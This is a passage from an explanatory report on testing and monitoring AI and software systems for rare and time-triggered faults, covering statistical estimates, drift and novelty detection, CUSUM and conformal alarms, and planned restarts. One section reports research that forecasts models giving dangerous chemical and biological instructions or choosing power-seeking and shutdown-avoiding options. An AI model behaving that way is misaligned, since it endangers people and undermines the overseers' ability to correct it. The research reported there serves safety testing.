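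For 29 February, $w$ is 1/1,461. A service that handled a million requests a day and failed on every request on leap day, but never on other days, would average 684 failures a day. That is within the 1,000 a day that 3,000 clean tests allow, but all million failures would happen on the same day. Tests can also miss a failure triggered by a counter. If a tester starts the retailer's conversation number at zero and holds 3,000 conversations, the number will not reach 32,768.

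The Bayesian formula also fails, because it assumes a constant failure rate. A Boeing 787 with the old software might have been powered continuously for 240 days. Starting from no earlier belief about the system, the formula would give a 96 per cent chance that the generator control units will run for another nine days. The real chance is zero, because their counter overflows after 248 days.

Butler and Finelli say in a footnote that if the failure probability changes with time, a tester must put the system into a state that belongs to each time of interest and test it there. They saw this as one more reason why measuring reliability was impractical. But if the state depends on a counter that a tester can set by hand, setting up and testing each state may take only a few minutes.

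### Estimating how much is still unseen

A tester can also estimate how often users will meet a situation that no test has included. The method comes from wartime codebreaking. I. J. Good published it in 1953, reporting work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts. The Good-Turing estimate is

$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

where $f_1$ is the number of situations seen exactly once and $n$ is the number of observations. Suppose the retailer sorts 1,000 conversations by the kind of problem the customer had:

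| Times a situation occurred | Situations | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 60 | 60 |
| Twice | 25 | 50 |
| 3 to 9 times | 40 | 210 |
| 10 times or more | 20 | 680 |
| Total | 145 | 1,000 |

The estimate is 60/1,000, or 6 per cent, so about seven of the next day's 120 conversations should involve a situation that is not in the records. Of the 1,000 recorded conversations, 60 involve a situation that occurs in no other. If we picked one of the 1,000 at random and pretended it had not happened yet, there would be a 6 per cent chance that its situation was new.

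Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applies the estimate to fuzzing, in which one program feeds another huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. In its example, a fuzzer tested an image library for a day without causing a crash. Each path through the library's code counted as a situation.

| Time | Inputs | Paths seen once | Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 1 in 142,000 |
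| 24 hours | 125 million | 95 | 1 in 1.3 million |

If no test has failed, the Good-Turing estimate also gives an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes a failure, according to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018). But the limit is loose because most new paths are harmless. For the same 125 million inputs, the rule of three would give an upper limit on the crash rate of about 1 in 42 million. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for deciding whether more tests of the same kind are likely to reach anything new.

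Small samples give only a rough answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee, valid for any mix of situations, that with probability $1-\gamma$ the error is at most

$$\frac{1}{n} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}$$

At 95 per cent confidence, the estimate from the retailer's 1,000 conversations could be off by up to 16 percentage points, so the unseen share could be anywhere from nothing to 22 per cent. A year's 43,800 conversations would reduce the possible error to 2.4 points. The actual error is usually smaller than these limits.

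The estimate also depends on how finely the tester divides situations. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies it to text from language models, notes that counting paraphrases as different items increases the number seen once, which raises the estimate. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the idea to situations with too few examples. In data from wearable movement sensors, they counted 14 situations when they divided the data by activity alone, and 78 when they added the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. With a still finer division, about 95 per cent of use fell in situations with fewer than five examples.

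They again found about 95 per cent in 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, and concluded that the problem is general. With so few admissions and such detailed codes, the result may mostly reflect the sample size. Their calculation also gave no weight to situations that never occurred in the data, so it is not really a Good-Turing estimate of the unseen part. A model can also handle a situation correctly even when the data contain few examples of it.

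For time-triggered faults, the estimate's worst limitation is that it assumes observations are random draws from an unchanging world. Suppose the retailer sorts its conversations only by calendar date. After 100 days, each date has occurred 120 times and none has occurred just once, so the estimated chance of meeting a new date is zero. Yet the next morning's first conversation is certain to have one. New products cause the same problem, because an estimate made in spring can't account for the electric bicycles that arrive in June. Fuzzing has a similar gap. *STADS* warns that its estimates cover only inputs the fuzzer can generate, and most fuzzers don't vary the current date.

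### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Testers can learn more from a language model than whether its reply passed, because the model generates each reply from a set of probabilities. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses those probabilities to predict failures in samples much larger than the ones tested. It defines a request's elicitation probability as the chance that the model's reply shows a given behaviour. A request that gets a safe reply in one test might still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a dangerous one. The researchers could calculate this chance directly from the token probabilities for an exact reply, but had to sample many replies for broader behaviours.

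As the number of requests $n$ grows, the highest elicitation probability among them tends to rise in a regular way. If $Q(n)$ is the level that one request in $n$ exceeds, then

$$-\ln\bigl(-\ln Q(n)\bigr) \approx c + k \ln n$$

for large $n$, where $c$ and $k$ are constants. Jones and colleagues fitted this line to the ten highest values in a small sample and extended it. An invented example with just two measured points shows how the calculation works:

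| Requests | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

With each tenfold increase in requests, the logarithm of the probability moves a third of the way to zero, from −6 to −4 and then to about −2.7 and −1.8. A tester who had seen only safe replies to 1,000 requests would still have reason to expect an unsafe one among the replies to 100,000 requests.

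In their main tests, Jones and colleagues wrote requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, then used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. Forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were that close 86 per cent of the time. They were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample.

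The average error, though, was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 per cent figure, the other 28 per cent must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The line is fitted to only ten values, so the result is sensitive to which requests were sampled.

The method also worked for less hostile requests. The researchers gave a model different system prompts and forecast how likely it was to choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Answers to such questions may be a poor guide to what an agent does with real tools.

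None of this would reveal a behaviour that switches on at a certain date. Jones and colleagues assume that the tested requests and the later ones come from the same distribution, and they note that beta-test data cannot account for changes over time. Their forecast works because some tested requests already come slightly closer to the behaviour than others. If a behaviour has almost no chance of occurring before the date and a high chance afterwards, earlier tests show no trend to extrapolate. For example, the retailer's yearless dates cause no confusion when an item bought in October is returned two weeks later, so the elicitation probabilities for such requests don't indicate what will happen in January.

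### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cut affected nearly a third of the city. Waymo had prepared its cars to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the cars sometimes request confirmation before choosing what to do.

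According to Waymo, the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sent so many requests for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited for answers on already congested streets. Waymo paused the service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, while Waymo's account refers to "response delays".

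A fairly small rise in demand can make a harmless queue unworkable. Suppose staff can answer ten requests a minute. If two arrive each minute, hardly anyone waits. If twelve arrive, the queue grows by two a minute, so after an hour 120 cars are waiting and the next one would wait twelve minutes. These numbers are only illustrative, because Waymo gave no figures for its requests or delays.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation procedure early in its deployment, and it had worked in smaller power cuts. Those successes were evidence only about a smaller fleet or fewer dark signals. A test with one car at one dark junction would probably have passed too. The rule of three treats each crossing as independent, but here each car's delay depended on how many others were requesting confirmation at the same time. More crossings on ordinary days would not have revealed the problem, but a simulation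 of the whole fleet during a large power cut might have.

The procedure had a limit that mattered only above a certain load, and the cars reached it that Saturday without anyone having to change anything. The date itself played no part in the failure. Waymo said afterwards that it was adjusting the procedure to its present scale and giving its cars information about regional power cuts.

### Choosing tests by state

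To get more confidence than ordinary sampling can give, a tester has to create the untested conditions deliberately. The place to start is with the list of clocks and counters and the dates in a sweep, because testing these ensures that the tests include states that could not appear in an ordinary sample.

Suppose the retailer can run 3,000 tests. If it runs them all on ordinary days and they all pass, it can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate on such days is below 0.1 per cent, but other days remain untested. If it divides them equally among 40 states, such as leap day, a full memory file and a counter near its limit, each state gets 75 tests. If those all pass, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate in any one state is 4 per cent, or about 9 per cent if the retailer wants 95 per cent confidence in all 40 limits together. These limits are weaker, but one test in the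 right state is enough to reveal a fault that appears every time its trigger occurs.

Combinations of conditions need the same approach. The retailer's rare refund fault needs three conditions that occur together in only one conversation in 20,000. A random sample would need about 60,000 conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of including that combination. If the tester has a list of eight yes-or-no conditions that includes these three, twelve well-chosen tests are enough to cover every combination of yes and no for any three conditions on the list. Each test needs repeating because the fault also depends on timing. The method can't cover a condition that isn't on the list.

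For a small component, a tester can sometimes check every case. Suppose the retailer uses a short program instead of the language model to apply the 30-day return limit, and the program receives two full dates. The years 2026 through 2040 contain 5,479 days, which make about 30 million pairs of dates. An ordinary computer can compare the program's answer for every pair with a second, independently written calculation. Because every pair is checked, the result covers leap days and New Years that haven't happened yet. When there are too many cases to try, a mathematical proof can sometimes cover them all.

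But a proof applies to a formal description of the program, not to the world around it. The date program could be perfect and still give wrong answers if the order records left out the year. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that, although proof tools had improved, nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

Checking small parts helps most when the important decisions depend on them. *Design for Validation* recommends building a system so that its reliability does not directly depend on quantities that nobody can measure accurately. The retailer could let the model propose refunds and have a small program block any that break the rules. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains how such a design can make the reliability calculation simple. If the model's mistakes are independent of whether the checking program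 has a fault, then

$$P(\text{wrong refund}) \le P(\text{model errs}) \times P(\text{checker has a fault})$$

If a model errs once in 1,000 refunds and there is a 1 per cent chance that the checker is faulty, the chance that a refund is wrong and the checker misses it is at most 1 in 100,000. On a day when a trigger makes the model err every time, that limit rises to 1 in 100. If the model and the checker both read the same date without a year, their mistakes are no longer independent and the calculation does not apply.

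## Monitoring a deployed system for unseen states

A deployed system will enter some states that were never tested, however carefully testers choose their tests. Monitoring means recording what the system does in use and checking the records for changes. A company that monitors a system has to decide what to record, what to compare the records with and how large a difference should raise an alarm.

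### What to record

Requests and replies alone are rarely enough to trace a dormant fault, because its trigger usually lies elsewhere in the system's state. For every request, the retailer would do well to record the following:

| Record | Example of a fault it helps to find |
|---|---|
| Complete input, including text that other programs add | The missing year |
| Reply, and every tool call with its result | Failed order look-ups |
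| Date and time, with the time zone | A hidden date in UTC |
| Uptime of each component | The B200 hang after 66 days |
| Counter values and size of the memory file | The conversation counter, the lost sofa note |
| Versions of the model, drivers and templates | A fault that arrived with an update |
| Time since the session's previous message | A fault that idle sessions trigger |
| Internal activations | Inputs unlike those in the tests |

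Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing its output, and only someone who runs the model can record them. Storing 4,096 two-byte activations per request takes about 8 GB a day for a system that handles a million requests daily. Storing every layer's activations for every token would take many thousands of times as much space.

The row about idle sessions is based on a bug in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes the change that introduced it, made on 26 March 2026. When a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, to save money. Instead, it deleted that reasoning again at every later turn, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive. The bug got through code reviews, automated tests and staff use,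 and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause.

Two other changes were making Claude Code worse that spring, for different users and on different dates, so the complaints looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Sorting them by idle time would probably have exposed the bug sooner. The bug also caused cache misses, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits faster. A graph of uncached tokens per request might also have revealed it.

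Logs are much less useful if each component keeps its own and nobody can match them up. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, lists fragmented logs as a barrier to monitoring. One remedy is to give each request an identifier that every component writes into its log.

Privacy rules can also keep engineers from reading the records. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers three bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's replies in August and early September 2025. Willison's *Anthropic* quotes the company's explanation that its privacy controls kept engineers from examining the conversations they needed. Uptime, counter values and version numbers contain little or no personal data, so a company can usually keep them for years even if it must delete the conversations.

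### What to compare the records with

Comparing live records with the test data shows whether customers are using the system in ways the tests covered. But testers write or select their cases, so the two will differ from the first day, and an alarm triggered by any difference would go off constantly.

Comparing this week with last week avoids that problem and catches sudden changes, but it can miss slow ones. If accuracy falls by 0.3 percentage points a week, each weekly drop looks too small to cause alarm, but the system loses almost 16 points in a year. Either comparison can also raise an alarm merely because customers have started asking about a new topic, such as electric bicycles.

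Asking a fixed set of questions every day holds the request $x$ constant in the formula $y_t = F(\theta, x_t, m_t, e_t)$, so a lasting change in the replies must come from the weights, the stored data or the serving software. If live results get worse while replies to the fixed set stay steady, either the live inputs have changed or the fault depends on a state that the fixed set does not reach.

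Keeping the set fixed takes some care. If a program adds today's date to each request, the tester can run the set twice, once with the real date and once with a constant date. If only the real-date results get worse, the date may be the cause. Each day, the agent should answer the questions using a fresh copy of its memory, so that it doesn't fill its live memory with notes about the test. The test program must also bypass any cache of finished replies, or it may receive yesterday's answers.

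Tests that always open a new session could run for years without triggering the Claude Code bug. The test program should therefore keep some conversations open and return to them after an hour, a day and a week.

### Detecting a change from one token

To detect that something has changed in a rented model or its serving software, a single token of output may be enough. Chauvin and colleagues designed the test behind their hourly checks of 189 endpoints. It sends the letter "x" ten times on a reference day and ten times today, and records the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens. For each token $i$, let $\bar{a}_i$ be the average on the reference day and $\bar{b}_i$ the average today. The difference between the two days is then

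$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\bar{a}_i - \bar{b}_i\right|$$

where $n$ is the number of different tokens that appeared. The values vary a little even when nothing has changed, so $D$ is never exactly zero. To find out whether it is larger than chance would explain, a program repeatedly shuffles the twenty replies into two random groups of ten and recalculates $D$. If only 30 of 10,000 shuffles give a value as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.003.

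Chauvin and colleagues compared this with two other methods on 290 altered copies of five small open models. In some copies they had removed a share of the weights:

| Method | Smallest share removed that it reliably detected | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 1 in 1,024 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 1 in 16 | $332 |
| 50-token replies to 25 prompts | 1 in 2 | $146 |

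The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. Across all the kinds of change tested, the advantage over the algebra questions was small enough to be due to chance. All three methods had trouble with a light form of fine-tuning.

Only 23 per cent of the endpoints that Chauvin's team could reach through OpenRouter returned log probabilities. For the rest, a customer can compare the text itself. *You've Changed* (2025) collects replies to fixed prompts at different times and applies the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares two samples on some numerical measure of the text. For every possible value of that measure, the test calculates the share of each sample at or below it, then uses the largest gap between the two shares. This method needs much more text than the one-token test.

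Either test can show that the system has changed, but not whether the agent now refuses valid refunds, so the retailer would also need the daily questions.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A fixed set of tests can't show that customers have begun to send requests unlike any it contains. Novelty detection, which researchers usually call out-of-distribution detection, scores each live input by how unfamiliar it is.

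One common score measures distance inside the model. Let $e(x)$ be the list of activations that an input produces in one of the last layers, and let $\mu_c$ be the average of those lists for known inputs of class $c$. The squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

$$d(x) = \min_c \, (e(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (e(x)-\mu_c)$$

where $\Sigma$, the covariance matrix, describes how the activations normally vary. Suppose there are only two activations, which vary independently with standard deviations of 10 and 1. An input that is 10 units from the average in the first has a score of $10^2/10^2 = 1$, which is ordinary. An input 10 units away in the second has a score of $10^2/1^2 = 100$.

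The other common score is the model's confidence, the highest probability it gives to any class:

$$C(x) = \max_c \, p(c \mid x)$$

The monitor flags an input if its confidence is low, on the assumption that a model is less sure about inputs it doesn't know.

Researchers often report the percentage of unfamiliar inputs that a detector lets through when its threshold accepts 95 per cent of familiar ones. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, measured this miss rate for seven detectors on 17 image collections. They used models that match pictures with words and did not tune the detectors for each collection. Every detector missed at least 89 per cent of the unfamiliar images in at least one collection. The ranking of the detectors changed with both the collection and the model.

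They attribute much of this to detectors using two different kinds of evidence. For example, one image might match the word "robin" with a score of 0.30 and every other word with 0.20, while a second image scores 0.20 and 0.10. "Robin" leads by 0.10 in both cases, but the first image matches every word better. The detector MCM uses only the best word's lead over the others, so it treats the two images alike, while MaxLogit uses the best score itself. On a collection of bird photographs, MCM missed 23 per cent of the unfamiliar images and MaxLogit missed 2 per cent, but MCM did better on ImageNet, a large general collection. Combining both kinds of evidence reduced MCM's average miss rate from 42.6 to 30.5 per cent.

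A detector's published ranking is therefore a poor reason to use it on other data. Methods that estimate a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled data have the same weakness. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares ten of them on 29 datasets and finds that they work for some shifts, such as artificially corrupted images, but not for all the complex shifts that occur in real use.

### When a harmful state looks ordinary

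Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better tuning won't solve the problem. A model trained to tell cars from trucks learns only what separates the two. If a dog has some of the features that mark a truck, the model may confidently classify it as a truck. The model's activations indicate whether an input looks unusual to that model, which is different from whether the input comes from a different distribution than the training data.

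In one experiment, a small model was trained on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then shown dogs. Mahalanobis distance scored the dogs higher than the known pictures only 54 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing. In a language task, a model learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and confidence scores failed to flag more than 90 per cent of the inputs from two other datasets. Unfamiliar inputs are not necessarily harmful, though. One of those datasets poses the same kind of question, so the model may have answered many of its items correctly.

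Larger models trained on more varied data made better detectors, but the improvement was slow. On the hardest images, any detector using even the largest model's activations would still have an error of more than 5 per cent. Training a model to be unsure about examples of unfamiliar images helped it detect similar ones, but lowered its accuracy on noisy or altered versions of familiar images by more than 10 points.

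A time-triggered fault may occur on ordinary input. Customers who want to return an assembled sofa use much the same words before and after the agent loses its note about sofas, so a detector that reads only their messages has nothing unusual to detect.

The retailer can cover some of these cases by comparing each recorded state with the range it has tested. If the longest soak test lasted 30 days and the largest test file held 100,000 tokens, the monitor raises an alarm on day 31 of uptime or when the file passes 100,000 tokens. This rule needs no statistics, and engineers can use each alarm to choose the next test. It works only for quantities on the list, and it misses untested combinations of values that are each within range.

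### Adding up small changes

Once the retailer has a daily measurement, it needs a rule for deciding when the measurement has changed. The simplest rule raises an alarm on any day with an extreme value, but a small, lasting change may never produce one. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, carries evidence over from one day to the next:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

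Here $x_t$ is the day's measurement, $k$ is an allowance slightly above the normal average, and an alarm goes off when $S$ exceeds a threshold $h$. On a typical day $x_t$ is below $k$, so $S$ falls back towards zero. The maximum keeps $S$ from going below zero, so that a run of good days doesn't hide a later decline.

Suppose the retailer sends the agent the same 400 questions each day. The agent gets 20 wrong on average, with a standard deviation of 4, and the retailer wants to detect a rise to 24. It sets $k$ halfway between the two, at 22, and $h$ at 16.

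| Day | Wrong replies | Minus 22 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 23 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 17 | −5 | 0 |
| 4 | 21 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 25 | +3 | 3 |
| 6 | 24 | +2 | 5 |
| 7 | 27 | +5 | 10 |
| 8 | 23 | +1 | 11 |
| 9 | 26 | +4 | 15 |
| 10 | 25 | +3 | 18 |

The alarm goes off on day 10, although no day has more than 27 wrong replies, which is less than two standard deviations above normal. The sum began to climb on day 5, so engineers would first look for something that changed around then.

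A higher $h$ gives fewer false alarms but a slower response. If the daily numbers are independent and follow a bell curve, a standard approximation gives these averages:

| Rule | Time between false alarms | Delay in detecting a rise from 20 to 24 |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, h = 12 | 118 days | 6 days |
| CUSUM, h = 16 | 336 days | 8 days |
| CUSUM, h = 20 | 930 days | 10 days |
| Any single day above 32 | 741 days | 44 days |

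CUSUM detects a small change much faster than the single-day rule does, at a similar rate of false alarms. The two detect a large change equally fast, because a day with 150 wrong replies triggers both immediately.

These figures depend heavily on knowing the normal average. If the true average is 21 instead of 20, the time between false alarms at $h = 16$ falls from 336 days to about 77. The retailer would need about two months of daily results to know the average to within one wrong reply. Correlation between one day's results and the next also makes false alarms more frequent, as it does with memory readings in a soak test.

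### Tests that someone can read every day

Ordinary significance tests are designed to be checked once. If the retailer runs a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate on new data every day, it has a more than 50 per cent chance of a false alarm within two weeks. Conformal test martingales can be checked any number of times, because they limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, apply the method to monitoring AI models. It begins by giving each prediction a strangeness score $v$, such as the difference between the predicted and actual number of hospital admissions. The new score's p-value is its place among $n$ earlier ones:

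$$p = \frac{\#\{v_i > v_{new}\} + u \cdot \#\{v_i = v_{new}\}}{n+1}$$

where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties, and the new score counts as tied with itself. If two of 99 earlier errors were larger than today's, $p$ lies between 0.02 and 0.03. As long as nothing changes, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

The monitor then acts like a gambler who bets that something has changed. It starts with a stake of 1, and after each observation multiplies it by

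$$1 + \varepsilon\,(p - 0.5)$$

where $\varepsilon$ can be −1, 0 or 1, and the monitor chooses it before seeing $p$. With $\varepsilon = -1$, the stake grows when p-values are small. If nothing has changed, the factor averages 1 and no way of betting can be expected to make money. The probability that the stake ever reaches $c$ times its starting value is then at most $1/c$, so an alarm at 100 has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever being false.

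If every p-value after a change is 0.1, the stake grows by a factor of 1.4 each time and passes 100 after 14 observations. No factor can exceed 1.5, so an alarm takes at least 12 observations even if every prediction is wildly wrong. The stake may also have shrunk during a long period without change, which delays the alarm further. The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, a variant, avoids this further delay by adding a new stake of 1 at every observation. It doesn't limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, but it guarantees an average of at least $c$ observations between false alarms.

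Prinster and colleagues tested both versions on three sets of real data in which they had created a harmful change artificially. They also tested an older method that tracks errors directly. The table gives the average number of observations between the change and the alarm:

| Data | WATCH, 1% chance of ever a false alarm | Older method, same guarantee | WATCH, 20,000 observations between false alarms |
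|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 |

Whether 20,000 observations between false alarms is acceptable depends on traffic. The retailer's agent handles 120 conversations a day, so its monitor would raise a false alarm about every five and a half months and detect a change like these in one or two days. A service with a million requests a day could have a false alarm every 29 minutes.

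WATCH is also designed to ignore harmless changes. If younger patients start to arrive and the model predicts well for them, an ordinary martingale still raises an alarm because the data have changed. WATCH instead gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones, and raises an alarm only if that adjustment fails or the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. A second martingale, which uses only the inputs, helps to tell these two causes apart.

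The method has two weaknesses for systems like the retailer's. Most strangeness scores can't be computed without the right answer, which may arrive weeks later or never. The guarantee also assumes that the order of the observations doesn't matter. Prinster and colleagues added an explicit condition of this kind after finding that an earlier version of their main theorem was wrong without it. An agent whose memory carries over from one conversation to the next may violate this assumption, so the real rate of false alarms could be higher than the guarantee allows.

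### How many alarms people can check

Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A detector catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest:

$$\frac{90}{90 + 0.01 \times 999{,}900} \approx 0.9\%$$

That makes about 10,090 alarms a day, of which one in 112 is real. If each alarm takes three minutes to review, checking them all takes about 504 hours a day, or 84 people working six hours each. A team of five could check 600 alarms a day and would find about five of the 90 harmful requests. For those five people to check every alarm, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.05 per cent, and a threshold that strict would probably miss many more harmful requests.

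A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is already lower than the 5 per cent usual in research, where the threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of familiar inputs. A 5 per cent rate would mean 50,000 false alarms a day.

Rao and colleagues report concern that people may not keep up with live monitoring at scale, but give no figure for how much a team can handle. Asking customers to report problems has limits too. One participant in NIST's workshops expected people to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy.

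The alarms can still be useful even if nobody reads most of them. With a steady average of 10,000 false alarms a day, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 100. A fault that added 1,000 alarms would stand out in the daily total, even though a single alarm is almost no evidence of a fault. Real traffic varies more than this, so the operator has to measure the normal variation before setting a CUSUM threshold. Sorting the alarms by recorded state can narrow the search. If 1 per cent of all requests set off an alarm, but 10 per cent do on servers that have run for more than 60 days, uptime is the obvious thing to investigate first.

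### What monitoring can do about a sudden trigger

Before a trigger occurs, a dormant fault may have no effect for these methods to detect. In that case monitoring gives no warning, but it can limit the damage. Suppose a service that handles a million requests a day starts failing on all of them at midnight on 29 February. If the alarm and the response together take an hour, about 42,000 requests fail instead of a million. If the only check is a fixed set of questions at noon, half a million fail before anyone knows.

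Busy services therefore need to run at least part of the fixed set every hour or more often. Waiting for confirmation also delays the response, as Azure's 75-minute wait on leap day in 2012 showed. An operator can use a fast, less reliable alarm to trigger minor, reversible steps, and a slower, more reliable one to trigger drastic steps.

Even a fast alarm comes too late for some failures. It would not have helped the crew of a Boeing 787 that lost all AC power while landing, and an agent can send a wrong payment before any monitor counts it.

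A monitor can warn early of a fault that builds up gradually, as the Patriot's did, or of a counter whose limit is known. The retailer could set an alarm for 30 days before each date on its list of clocks and counters. It could also run the daily questions on a spare copy of the system with the clock set 30 days ahead. A date fault that the questions can trigger would then show up a month before it reached customers.

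### What official bodies ask for

NIST's report is the most detailed official account so far of how organisations monitor AI systems, but it sets no requirements. Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops and 87 publications, and divided monitoring into six kinds: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure gives consistent service, how people interact with it, security, compliance with rules, and wider effects on society. Time-triggered faults fall mainly under the first two. Workshop participants said they lacked agreed baselines, thresholds for action and reliable sets of correct answers, and had no settled view on how often to check.

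Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act, in the text adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants (Annex III) and safety components of products such as machinery (Annex I). The retailer's refund agent would probably not count. The same text requires providers to keep automatic logs for at least six months, which is too short to trace a fault like the one in the 787's 248-day counter.

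Sources differ on when the monitoring duty starts. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement*, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 with a grace period. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* shows that the amendment postponed the obligations for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to December 2027 for Annex III and August 2028 for Annex I. The amendment also revised the rules on monitoring. But Digital Policy Alert lists the monitoring and incident-reporting duties as applicable since 2 August 2026 for some Annex I products.

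One possible explanation is that the monitoring duty is in a different chapter of the Act from the main requirements for high-risk systems, so postponing only the chapter with those requirements would not delay the duty. The start dates are in Article 113, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the amended text with the changes marked. A provider of an Annex I product should check Article 113 before relying on the 2028 date.

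## Restarting, containing and diagnosing

When an alarm goes off, operators often restart the system before they know what is wrong. Many also restart on a schedule, to clear whatever builds up during a long run before it does harm. Both habits work well against some dormant faults but do nothing about others, and an unplanned restart can destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

### What a restart clears

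Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995), in *Software rejuvenation*, described the planned restart as ending a program in an orderly way and immediately starting it again from a clean internal state. For a server, they proposed doing this regularly at its idlest time. How much it clears depends on which part of the system restarts:

| Action | Clears | Leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the serving software | Its leaked memory, its request timer, old certificates it holds in memory | Counters in the GPUs |
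| Reset the GPUs | The counter behind the B200 hang | The agent's memory file, the conversation number |
| Start a new agent session | Text that has piled up in the conversation | The agent's notes |
| Restore an old copy of the memory file | Every note written since, right or wrong | Everything outside the file |

None of these actions changes the calendar date, a drive's total hours or the courier's timetable.

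An agent's notes are meant to survive a restart, so any mistakes in them survive too. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left AI agents on a simulated island for thirty hours, restarting each agent's session every hour but keeping its memory files. Removing a false belief from the files afterwards improved performance in later tests, while removing notes about a useful technique made the agent worse at the task that needed it. Wiping the whole memory would have removed both the false belief and the technique. Zhu and colleagues count such wipes among the events that make an agent lose knowledge.

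Ordinary software has the same problem. According to Jing, Mai and colleagues (2025), existing recovery methods either discard all state, which causes long downtime, or keep all of it, which is quick but brings the fault back. Their system, Phoenix, lets a program keep its long-lived data and discard the rest. The retailer could likewise keep the supervisor's note about sofas and clear the caches.

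A milder step is to refresh only what an agent knows about its surroundings, but this can also do harm. In the paired runs of *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026), refreshing made some tasks succeed and others fail. A rule for choosing when to refresh raised the success rate by 3 percentage points over 300 runs, a net gain of nine successes, and helped most when the agent's information was badly out of date.

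### Choosing the interval

The model that Huang and colleagues proposed has four states: healthy, degraded but still working, failed, and restarting. Dohi, Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi, in *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation*, extended it to failure risks that change over time. Suppose the operator restarts the system $t$ hours after it begins to degrade, unless it has already failed. The average cost per hour is

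$$C(t) = \frac{K_f\,F(t) + K_r\,\bigl(1-F(t)\bigr)}{L(t)}$$

where $K_f$ is the cost of a failure, $K_r$ the cost of a planned restart, and $F(t)$ the probability that the system fails before the restart. $L(t)$ is the average time from one fresh start to the next, including downtime.

In one of their examples, read here in hours and dollars, a failure costs $3,000 and a planned restart $150. The system stays healthy for 240 hours on average and would fail after another 480, with a risk that grows steadily once degradation has begun. The formula then gives:

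| Restart after degradation begins | Chance of failing first | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 0% | $0.62 |
| After 30 hours (the best choice) | 0.3% | $0.59 |
| After 100 hours | 3% | $0.72 |
| After 200 hours | 13% | $1.19 |
| Never | 100% | $4.16 |

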